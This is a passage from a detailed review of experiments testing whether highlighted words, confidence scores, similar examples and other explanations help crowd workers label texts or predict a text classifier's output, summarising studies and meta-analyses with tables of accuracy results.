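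Workers did about as well with these keywords as with the network's own passages. To Carton and colleagues, this suggests that simple methods may be just as effective as sophisticated ones if they catch enough of the relevant content. The result is also some evidence against the idea that workers use highlights to check a model's reasons, because they should then have done worse with words from a different model.

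The comparison is not very sensitive, though, because workers often saw nearly the same screen regardless of the display. The network predicted "nontoxic" for about half the comments, and the researchers report that all three displays highlighted little or nothing in those. No workers saw the keywords alone or with the logistic regression's own prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how a linear classifier's words affect people judging that classifier's predictions.

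### A pilot with a linear classifier's own words

Bansal and colleagues tested exactly that combination in a pilot study. Workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative with help from a logistic regression classifier. All of them saw its prediction and its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the predicted label. There were three groups of 50 workers:

- One group saw only the prediction and confidence.
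- Another also saw the most influential words for the predicted class, a display the researchers call Explain-Top-1.
- The last group saw influential words for both classes in different colours, which they call Explain-Top-2.

The highlighted words came from the classifier's own weights, so approximation error could not explain a poor result. Neither kind of highlighting significantly changed workers' overall accuracy. Compared with showing only the classifier's confidence, the one-class display slightly improved accuracy when the classifier's prediction was right and lowered it when the prediction was wrong.

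The two-class display had a weaker version of the same effect. The researchers think the opposing words encouraged workers to consider the other answer. For example, a review might open with praise and end with a complaint, and if only the praise is coloured, a worker can easily stop reading before the complaint.

Workers also said they wanted better explanations, and some were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to match the classifier's behaviour. The pilot was small, with 50 workers per group. If they varied about as much as workers in the main study, that was probably enough to detect a difference of about four points, but not a much smaller one.

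### The main study

Because of these complaints, Bansal and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a neural language model, and chose the highlighted words with LIME. They also tested highlights picked by one of the researchers, who selected a short, convincing phrase for each class in each review. These highlights were meant to show how much good explanations could achieve.

The main study's three tasks used beer reviews, book reviews and logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). For each kind of review, the researchers chose 50 unambiguous examples on which the model was 84% accurate. It was 65% accurate on the 20 LSAT questions. Highlighting individual words cannot show a logical contradiction, so the LSAT explanations were short written arguments, and the results from that task are only indirect evidence about highlighted words.

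About 100 workers who had passed a screening test used each display. After every answer, they learned whether it was correct. For the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%, neither of which a worker could get by always copying the model.

The study also introduced an "adaptive" display that highlighted words for the predicted class when the model's confidence was high and for both classes when it was low. The researchers hoped to keep the one-class display's advantage when the model was right and the two-class display's advantage when it was wrong. They set the threshold at the median confidence, about 89%, so each version appeared on 25 reviews.

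*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compiles the average accuracy for each group of workers. The figures are in half-point steps.

| Display | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, with one-class explanations | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
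| The same, with two-class explanations | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, with adaptive explanations from the model | 88% | 92% | – |
| The same, with adaptive explanations from a person | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |
| Model alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |

All the LSAT explanations came from a person. Differences of about a point in this table mean little. Bansal and colleagues report a relative gain of 2.2% from the prediction and confidence on book reviews, slightly less than these averages imply.

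Every group with help did better than both the unaided workers and the model. No display had achieved this complementary performance on the hotel reviews. But adding explanations to the model's confidence made no significant difference, either with the one-class display (p = 0.24 on beer reviews, 0.22 on book reviews and 0.64 on the LSAT) or with the adaptive display. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than those chosen by LIME, so poor word choice is unlikely to be the only reason the explanations didn't help.

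The model and the workers were not perfectly matched in skill. The researchers had chosen the texts using earlier estimates of human accuracy, and in the main study the model outscored unaided workers by 2 points on beer reviews and 7 on the LSAT. Copying the model's answers could therefore explain some of the improvement over unaided work. It could not make the explanations look helpful, because once a group is more accurate than the model, copying more answers at random lowers the group's score.

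### When the model was right and when it was wrong

Although the averages are similar, one-class explanations raised accuracy on beer reviews and the LSAT when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on eight of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of about five points on those cancels a gain of one point on the other 42.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, workers with the one-class display were 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence. Bansal and colleagues found that most unaided workers had correctly judged most of the book reviews that the model got wrong. They suspect that workers who used the model noticed its obvious mistakes early and became more cautious. In a sample of written comments, 30% of workers on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

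The adaptive display partly worked as intended. Workers agreed less with predictions in which the model had little confidence, and on beer reviews they were more accurate on wrong predictions than with the one-class display. But overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The model's confidence was often low on difficult texts, where workers who doubted the prediction might still not find the right answer. When the model was confident and wrong, the adaptive display, like the one-class display, showed only the words that supported its prediction.

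Workers rarely used explanations for their intended purpose of finding errors. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 comments about how people had used the model's help. Among workers who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the model's reasoning. Another 9% used them to read faster. One worker who checked the reasoning became cautious after noticing that the model sometimes focused on the wrong points.

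### Why confidence was hard to beat

The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews in the half where it was more confident, and on 18 of the 25 in the other half. A worker who saw only the confidence score could therefore copy the confident predictions and judge the rest alone. If the worker was 82% accurate on the rest, the unaided average for beer reviews, overall accuracy would be 89%, the same as the actual score with confidence alone. Workers may find low-confidence reviews harder than average, so this strategy is only a possible explanation for the result.

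Some workers followed a rule like this. Of the 90 who mentioned using confidence, 27% gave a threshold below which they were likely to distrust the model, usually between 80% and 100%. Getting the same information from highlighted words takes more work, because the worker has to decide whether the words are good evidence and how strongly they favour the prediction.

This makes confidence a demanding baseline, and a reader might object that many labelling tools show only a predicted label. Bansal and colleagues reply that most models can produce a confidence score, which usually reflects how likely the model is to be wrong. RoBERTa's raw scores were unreliable, so they first adjusted them using texts with known labels. No group in their study saw the prediction without confidence, so the study cannot show whether words would help such a group. The toxicity experiment tested this and found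 no gain in accuracy.

### Objections to these experiments

Both teams chose their texts partly by whether the model was right, which makes its error rate artificial. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably made workers more sceptical of the model and changed their sensitivity to toxic language. They argue that people cannot show that they can catch mistakes unless the sample contains enough of them. The classifier also really made these errors, and only their frequency was artificial. When the researchers analysed correct and wrong predictions separately, highlights did not significantly change accuracy on either.

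Bansal and colleagues argue that if explanations cannot help a person and an equally accurate classifier do better together than either does alone (complementary performance), that will be even harder to achieve when one is much more accurate than the other. The argument is reasonable for that goal, but it does not apply to an employer who would be satisfied if weak workers matched a strong classifier.

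Even if a classifier and the workers are equally accurate, neither can correct the other when both mislabel the same texts. Book reviews offered less to gain from the classifier, because there were few that it labeled correctly and most people labeled incorrectly.

Another objection is that workers had little time to learn how the classifier behaved. They spent about eight minutes on the toxic comments and 13 minutes on the beer or book reviews. Workers in the later study had some chance to learn because they got feedback after every review, and a few reported changing their approach after the classifier misled them. But they saw it make only eight mistakes, which is not many for learning what a bad explanation looks like. People who work with one classifier for weeks might do better.

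The stakes were also low. Bansal and colleagues tried to motivate workers with bonuses, but they accept that their results may not apply to experts making serious decisions, such as medical diagnoses. Carton and colleagues accept that real moderators have training, written rules and the surrounding conversation to guide them. They say they aimed to test explanations on a task where people's intuitions may conflict with an outside standard, not to build a moderation tool. This objection matters less for crowd labelling, where short tasks and small payments are normal.

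A more serious concern is that in both studies the prediction and highlights appeared together with the text, so workers could hardly form an independent opinion first. Both teams suggest asking for an initial answer before showing any help, but they note that workers would then lose the time that highlights save.

### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, including some on images and tables of numbers. Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles on explanations in 2022, and Haag (2026) pooled three times as many in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered 106 experiments, with or without explanations, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The same three researchers then built a system in which AI agents find new papers and extract their results, and they report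 its findings from 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

All four express results as standardised differences, which divide the difference between two group averages by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among workers who saw highlights and predicted labels on the hotel reviews, the spread in accuracy was about nine percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be a little under one point.

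| Meta-analysis | AI help compared with people alone | Effect of explanations | Text tasks, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | +0.59 | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.72 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | +0.64 | No significant difference | +0.41 |
| Haag, 2026 | +0.52 | +0.09 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | +0.53 | Associated with larger gains | – |

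In the rows for 2022 and for Haag, the help in the second column always includes explanations. The third column in those rows, which matters most here, compares people who saw explanations with people who had AI help without them. Haag's estimate draws on 7,706 participants and is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it falls from 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias to 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. For explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as word highlights, Haag found an effect of 0.11, which would be about one percentage point on the hotel reviews. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation.

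An average close to zero can also result from gains in some tasks and losses in others. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested rule-based explanations on two tabular datasets. According to figures compiled by Schemmer and colleagues, adding the rules to a prediction lowered people's accuracy from 63.9% to 60% when they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and raised it from 70% to 73% when they predicted income. Alufaisan and Marusich found that participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but that explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

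Schemmer and colleagues found that people with explained predictions did much better than people alone on text (an effect of 0.72) but not on tabular data (0.01). Because the people alone had no help at all, the text figure includes the benefit of seeing the prediction. Three of the 23 text comparisons also involve no highlighted words or written reasons, because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation in the study of beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions. Only three of their comparisons between explained predictions and predictions alone concern text, and all three come from the toxicity experiment. The effects there were −0.09 for keywords, −0.02 for full highlights and 0.01 for partial highlights.

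One of the text studies they pooled, by Liu, Lai and Tan, did use a linear classifier. People guessed a person's profession from a short biography, and their accuracy rose from 63.5% without help to 73.4% when they saw the classifier's prediction and coloured words. No group saw only the prediction, so it is unclear how much the words contributed.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.62 in studies with explanations and by 0.65 in studies without them. They concluded that researchers might do better to study other things, such as how to divide a task between people and AI. On text tasks, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.41, but they did no better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (−0.17, not significantly different from zero).

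In their 2026 analysis, by contrast, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That result is exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. It also has little bearing on word weights, because the researchers excluded simple classifiers. Crowd workers in these studies benefited less from AI than other participants did.

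A more consistent pattern in the 2024 analysis is that teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, still below the AI. On bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

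The results for book reviews fit this idea. Of the three tasks, this was the only one on which unaided workers were more accurate than the model, and the only one on which one-class explanations improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

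## Tests of whether workers understand the classifier

The experiments described so far measured how accurately people labelled texts with highlights. Other researchers have tested whether highlights teach people how the classifier works, by asking them to predict its output, choose the better of two classifiers, repair a bad one, or edit a text until the classifier changed its answer. People can do well at any of these tasks without labelling texts more accurately.

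### Labelling a text and predicting the classifier

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes an e-mail from an atheism newsgroup that a classifier mislabeled as being about Christianity. The highlighted words included "seminary", "thanks" and "proofs", which are all more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Workers asked to guess the classifier's prediction wrongly answered "atheism", which was the e-mail's correct label and what anyone might guess after reading it.

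When workers guess what label the classifier will predict, a guess is correct if it matches the classifier's label, so their accuracy is their rate of agreement with the classifier. A worker who gives the same wrong label as the classifier is therefore correct in this task, although that answer would count as over-reliance in a labelling task.

When a classifier is right, predicting its output and labelling the text correctly have the same answer. A worker who knows nothing about an 87%-accurate classifier can therefore predict 87% of its outputs by labelling every text correctly. To test whether workers understand the classifier, researchers have to include many of its mistakes. If it is wrong on half the texts, labelling every text correctly predicts only half of its outputs.

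Changing a classifier's prediction takes less knowledge than predicting it. The invented film review with the slow scenes and the superb finale scored −1.2, and the three uses of "slow" contributed −4.5. Deleting them raises the score to +3.3 and changes the prediction to "positive". A worker editing the review only has to know that "slow" lowers the score. The worker would have to weigh "slow" against "superb" and all the other words to predict the original label. Neither task requires an opinion on whether the reviewer liked the film.

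### Choosing between two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether workers could tell which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Both were non-linear support vector machines that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained one on the original messages and the other on a version from which they had removed many misleading features by hand. They then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages about each subject.

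| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion to pick the better of two classifiers. The worse one had the higher score on the usual test. Workers saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side, with six words for each of six messages. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. In the most successful version, which used LIME and chose messages that together covered many important words, 89% of workers picked the better classifier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Workers also did well with a simpler way of finding the words, but less well when the messages were chosen at random.

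This is good evidence that people without training can recognise an absurd reason for a prediction. But every worker judged the same pair of classifiers, one of which relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", so the result may not extend to two classifiers that both use plausible words. Also, no group saw the messages and predictions without explanations. In place of that comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice any serious problem.

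A smaller test with photographs did compare people's answers before and after they saw explanations. The researchers deliberately trained a bad logistic regression on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations lowered trust in the bad classifier, but answering the same questions twice may also have prompted some students to reconsider, and all of them had taken a course in machine learning.

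### Removing misleading words

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the worse religion classifier. Ten workers each saw ten messages with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five more workers repaired each of the ten new classifiers, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

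The classifiers' accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3%, although the workers never saw those pages. The improvement was larger when the messages were chosen to cover many important words than when they were chosen at random. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds of cleaning took about 11 minutes. Over those rounds, workers removed about 200 words, of which 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

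Such high agreement suggests that the task needed only common sense, since "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism. On the fake hotel reviews, common sense could do harm, because a person might well delete "Chicago" and "my", which help to separate the two classes in that collection.

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) had already proposed letting people correct a classifier through its words, in programs that learn from individual users. When the same group tried this with a text classifier in *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (2011), people struggled to work out which of the many words to adjust. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues therefore built a version that started with only ten words, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015).

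Their classifier sorted messages into hockey and baseball using naive Bayes, a method that estimates how likely each word is to occur in each class. With two classes, this amounts to a linear classifier:

score = starting value + sum of (count of word × ln(probability of word in hockey / probability of word in baseball))

People could add or remove words and drag bars up or down to change a word's probability in either class, which changes its weight. The 77 participants came from the local community and a university, and had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full system, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both groups started with ten labelled messages and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

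People with the full system added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, including most of the original ten. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the group that only labelled. Their classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77. But when the researchers retrained all the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, those from the group that only labelled scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. If crowd workers make labels cheap, as they are hired to do, plain labelling may be the better way to improve a classifier.

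The researchers also tested how well people understood the classifier. Participants read 12 short messages, predicted which topic the classifier would choose for each, and explained why. Those who had used the full system averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the others averaged 10.4. About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic. But the full-system group could see a chart of the important words during the test, so part of their advantage came from reading it.

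Kulesza and colleagues report that people who scored higher on understanding also built better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28, p = 0.013). This correlation covers both groups together, and one group did better on both measures, so it could appear even if understanding didn't affect how well anyone corrected the classifier.

### Guessing the output from highlighted words

In Nguyen's main experiment, workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower guessed a neural network's output. They saw a film review or a newsgroup message with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and they knew that the network could be wrong. Nguyen collected 8,100 answers from 445 workers on film reviews and 7,200 answers from 406 workers on messages. The network was 83% accurate on film reviews and 94% on messages, but Nguyen included extra texts that it had misclassified, so it was wrong on 62 of the 162 film reviews and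 44 of the 144 messages in the experiment.

Five methods were used to choose the words. The first picked them at random. The next two used LIME, one with 500 shortened texts and the other with 5,000. The fourth, word omission, deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. For a linear classifier, this would rank the words by weight × value. The fifth, saliency, used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input value.

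Pooling the displays with 10 and 20 words gives these shares of correct guesses:

| Words chosen by | Films, network right | Films, network wrong | Messages, network right | Messages, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57% | 45% | 66% | 52% |
| LIME, 500 texts | 82% | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| LIME, 5,000 texts | 89% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Word omission | 91% | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Saliency | 89% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

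The informative columns are those for film reviews the network misclassified. Workers who judged these reviews for themselves would have guessed the network's answer wrongly, but with real highlights they guessed it correctly about 80% of the time. Those correct guesses would have been errors in a labelling task.

The highlights were very persuasive, but this doesn't show that workers understood the network. Nguyen chose words that supported the predicted class, so workers could often guess the answer from the highlighted words. If "terrific" and "brilliant" are highlighted, a worker can guess "positive" without knowing how the network would treat any other review. This is called label leakage, and it raised workers' scores on this test.

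The highlighted words were less useful when their meaning did not match their effect on the prediction. In one negative film review that the network classified as positive, the highlighted words included "unhappy", "hair", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned from its training texts to associate the two names with positive reviews. Most workers guessed its prediction wrongly, since nothing about the names is positive in itself. Nguyen suggests also showing workers the evidence against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in each class.

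### Automatic scores and human guesses

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often score explanations automatically. Nguyen compared two such scores with the workers' results. Both are calculated by deleting words in order of their supposed importance. One of them, the switching point, is the share of a text's words that must be deleted before the prediction changes, so a lower number means a better explanation. For film reviews, it was 68% when words were deleted in random order and 6% when word omission was used to rank them.

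The other score measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops:

AOPC = (sum of the drops after deleting the top 1, 2, …, K words) / (K + 1)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Nguyen set K to 10 and averaged the result over all texts.

The automatic scores broadly matched the workers' results. Random words did worst on both measures, and LIME with few shortened texts generally did worse than the better methods. When Nguyen replaced some of the ten best words in film reviews with random ones, both AOPC and workers' accuracy fell. Workers guessed about 86% of the classifier's outputs correctly with all ten real words, and 65% with only two.

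The match was much weaker for individual texts. On film reviews, the correlations between AOPC and the share of correct guesses ranged from only 0.15 to 0.37, though Nguyen calls the correlations moderate. For one group of newsgroup messages, the correlation was negative. Only five workers judged each display, so chance would have weakened any correlation. The network's confidence also weakened the match. When confidence in a prediction was very high, more words had to be removed before the prediction changed, which made the explanation look poor, yet workers found such predictions easier to guess. An automatic score can help identify a bad method of choosing words, but it can't predict whether a given display will help a person.

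### Guessing after the highlights have gone

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to prevent explanations from giving away the model's output. They criticised Nguyen's experiment and others for showing explanations on the same texts for which people had to predict that output, and for having no group that saw the texts without explanations. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new texts. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions on the same new texts, so any improvement would have to come from the explanations. The model was right on half the texts, so people could not succeed by labelling them correctly.

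In a counterfactual test, people saw a text, its true label and the model's prediction, and had to predict the model's output for an edited version of the text. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with sentences from film reviews, which a neural network classified with 81% accuracy. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the network's outputs. Showing them LIME's five words and their weights added 1.0 percentage point across the two tests (p = 0.83). The margin of error was almost ten points either way, so the study may have missed a useful gain. LIME added 11 points (p = 0.014) on a table of personal data used to predict income. This may be because people can learn how a few fixed columns affect the output,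 whereas every sentence contains new words.

People also gave LIME the highest average rating on film reviews for showing why the system "thought what it did", but their ratings did not predict whether they would guess correctly.

Crowd workers did no better with more examples. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), each worker studied 40 film reviews with explanations of a model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for 20 other reviews without explanations. Workers guessed correctly 68% of the time after studying words chosen by LIME, 69% after studying words chosen by the model's attention values, and 75% after studying random words. None of the differences was significant. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the workers had to remember what they had learned, which some of the undergraduates in that test had said was hard.

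*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) still used the weaker kind of test, in which participants predict a model's output while looking at its explanation of the same text. The researchers also picked texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so participants could predict most outputs just by labelling the texts correctly.

### Editing reviews to change the prediction

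Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, suspected that predicting a model's output is too hard after seeing a few examples. They added an easier task, in which workers edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident. The reviews came from the collection of genuine and fake reviews that Lai and Tan had used. They used two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words (87.8% accurate) and the neural model BERT (89.8%).

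The 173 Mechanical Turk workers each spent about 90 minutes on 30 reviews, for $20 plus bonuses. For each review, a worker guessed the classifier's prediction, saw the answer, and then had up to three minutes to edit the review while watching the classifier's confidence change in real time. Workers were not allowed to alter the experience the reviewer described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

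Workers saw one test review after every two training reviews, which left them little time to forget. Some groups saw highlights while editing the training reviews, but no group saw them on the test reviews. There were seven groups of about 25 workers, each with a different combination of classifier and help. For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own weights (its coefficients). For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the actual text.

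LIME and integrated gradients explain only individual predictions. Arora and colleagues also wanted a global explanation, one that holds for all reviews. They recorded BERT's predictions for another 13,700 hotel reviews and trained a linear classifier to reproduce those predictions, which it did 88.2% of the time. One group of workers saw highlights based on the linear classifier's weights. Another saw the same highlights plus a fixed list of the 20 words that most favoured each class.

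| Classifier and help during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Predictions changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no help | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, no help | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
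| BERT, linear imitation's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same with word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The falls in confidence are in percentage points. The effects below differ slightly from the gaps in the table because the researchers adjusted for workers seeing different test reviews.

No explanation significantly improved workers' guesses. For the logistic regression, the effect was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 6.7). Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because workers could edit the reviews and see how the predictions changed. On average, workers made 7.5 edits per review and so saw predictions for about 225 versions. They could still barely predict even the linear classifier, a type of model that many researchers regard as easy to interpret.

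Results were better for editing. Seeing the logistic regression's weights while editing increased the fall in its confidence by 13.8 points, as expected when the display shows which words to delete. In the test reviews, which had no highlights, the effect was 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level, but their confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is borderline. In the test, workers who had seen the weights did not change significantly more predictions than workers who had not.

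For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped workers in the test. Highlights from a linear model that imitated BERT had a borderline effect of 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7). With the word list added, the effect was 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9), and the share of predictions workers changed was 18.7 percentage points higher than among workers without help.

A global list has some advantages over highlights. Highlights can only mark words already in the review, so they show an editor what to remove, while a list also shows what to add. In the test, about 18% of the insertions contained words from the list. The list also stayed the same throughout, while LIME's weights for a word can change from one review to the next. Workers at their own computers could have written the list down, in which case the test would partly measure the effect of having the list rather than remembering it.

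The experiment did not show workers a list of the logistic regression's top-weighted words, the combination that matters most for linear classifiers. A linear classifier's weights are already global, so listing the largest ones would not require a second model to imitate it. But the workers who dealt with the logistic regression saw its weights only as highlights. A list might have helped them as much as it helped the workers who edited against BERT.

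### From knowing the classifier to labelling texts

Workers learned which label a few words made the classifier more likely to predict, but not how to add up the words' weights. Arora and colleagues say they prefer the editing task because it can detect this partial knowledge. The remaining question is how much such knowledge helps workers label text accurately.

Suppose a worker guesses a hidden prediction correctly with probability s, whether or not the prediction is right, and gives that guess as the label. With two classes, the label is correct if the guess and the prediction are both right or both wrong. If p is the classifier's accuracy, then:

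accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

Workers who had seen the logistic regression's weights correctly guessed 54.5% of its predictions, and the model was 87.8% accurate. If the workers' guesses were used as labels, 53.4% of the labels would be correct, which is barely better than chance. This fits the small gains that Lai and colleagues found when workers took a tutorial and then labelled hotel reviews without help.

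A worker who could predict the classifier's labels perfectly would be 87.8% accurate and would repeat all its mistakes. To do better, the worker would need to know something about hotel reviews that the classifier had not learned. Arora and colleagues mention an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people estimated property values with the help of different models. Participants could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and they could not correct either model's mistakes.

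Workers can also label more accurately without knowing anything about the classifier, as they did with Lai and colleagues' written guidelines. Conversely, a worker who has learned that "We" scores better than "My husband and I" can edit a fake review so that the classifier mislabels it, but the review is still fake.

Recognising bad reasons is the skill most likely to carry over to labelling, since it could help workers reject wrong predictions. But Ribeiro and colleagues' workers could look at several messages before deciding which classifier to distrust, and they did not have to say which of its predictions were wrong. In a labelling task, workers have to judge the prediction for every text, and a prediction can be correct even when the reason given for it is absurd.

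In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews to study what people believe about an AI system. They also insist on measuring how well the person and the system perform together. Neither Nguyen nor Arora and colleagues asked their workers both to label the texts and to predict the classifier's output. An experiment with both tasks, on separate texts, could show whether the workers who understand a classifier best also label most accurately with its help.

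## Experiments comparing words with other kinds of help

A highlighted word gives a worker no context or reasoning, which may be why highlights have improved workers' judgement so little. Similar texts, whole sentences or an explanation in plain English might help more. If they don't, the format is probably not the main problem, and explaining a classifier's predictions may be a poor way to help people label text.

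Few experiments compare explanation formats fairly, which requires changing only the explanation, not the texts or the classifier, and reporting accuracy separately for the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

### Similar examples

Similar texts that already have a correct label might help a worker who is unsure about a text. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that compared such examples with highlights. Non-expert participants predicted income from census data and occupation from short biographies. The three conditions were no help, a model's prediction with a display of how much each feature contributed, and the prediction with similar examples. For the biographies, the model was a bag-of-words classifier.

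On biographies, people were most accurate with examples, less accurate with highlighted features and least accurate without help. On income, people were again most accurate with examples, but those with highlighted features did worse than those without help. Examples were the only kind of help that improved overall performance on either task. Kenny and colleagues caution that some of these differences may not be statistically significant.

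People without help saw no prediction, so the cleaner comparison is between highlights and examples, which both came with one.

One likely advantage of examples is that they contain information the prediction does not. Suppose a classifier labels a surgeon's biography "professor" because it mentions a university and several publications. Highlights would mark those words. But a similar biography from the training set might belong to another surgeon with a university post, which would give the worker a reason to doubt the prediction.

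This won't always work, since a text that misleads the classifier may also resemble texts of the wrong class. When Kenny and colleagues reconstructed the biography task, they aimed for cases in which the classifier was right 62.5% of the time and the most similar biography had the right occupation about 63% of the time. With five possible occupations, that made a single example a useful clue, about as good as the classifier's prediction.

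In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, workers did no better when shown similar reviews as examples than when shown highlighted words. But each pair of examples contained one genuine and one deceptive review, so their labels could not favour either answer.

The rankings for income and biographies combine all cases, so they don't show whether examples helped people reject wrong predictions. Blindly accepting predictions is a less likely explanation here than for the hotel reviews, because accepting every prediction would have been right only about 62.5% of the time.

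### AI models in place of participants

Experiments like this are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace human participants. They told 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, to act as participants in a user study. For each task, they gave each model five labelled examples and then had it judge 416 cases under three conditions: no help, a prediction with LIME weights, and a prediction with the two most similar training examples.

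The researchers ranked the three conditions by average accuracy and used a rank correlation to compare this order with the one Chen and colleagues had found in people. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three conditions, it is 0.5 if two adjacent places are swapped.

The biography task did not work as a test because, unlike the people in the original experiment, the models were so accurate without help that no explanation could add much. The researchers therefore moved the biography results to an appendix and based their main analysis on the income task.

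All 14 correlations on income were positive, and four models reproduced the human order exactly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that ranked the three conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time. Models with similar training may also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to people.

The method looks especially unsuitable for comparing displays in text labelling. Kenny and colleagues advise extra caution with text classification because models do it so well unaided. They also found that models more often reproduced a difference between two conditions when the difference in people was large (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). Displays for text labelling often differ by only a few percentage points, and models are least reliable at reproducing differences that small, although that is where a substitute for human participants would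 be most useful.

### Whole sentences

Highlighting a whole sentence keeps words in context, such as "not" before "good", and gives workers one place to look. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment with BERT, workers who saw highlighted sentences were more accurate on film reviews than those who saw highlighted words, but less accurate than those who saw plain text.

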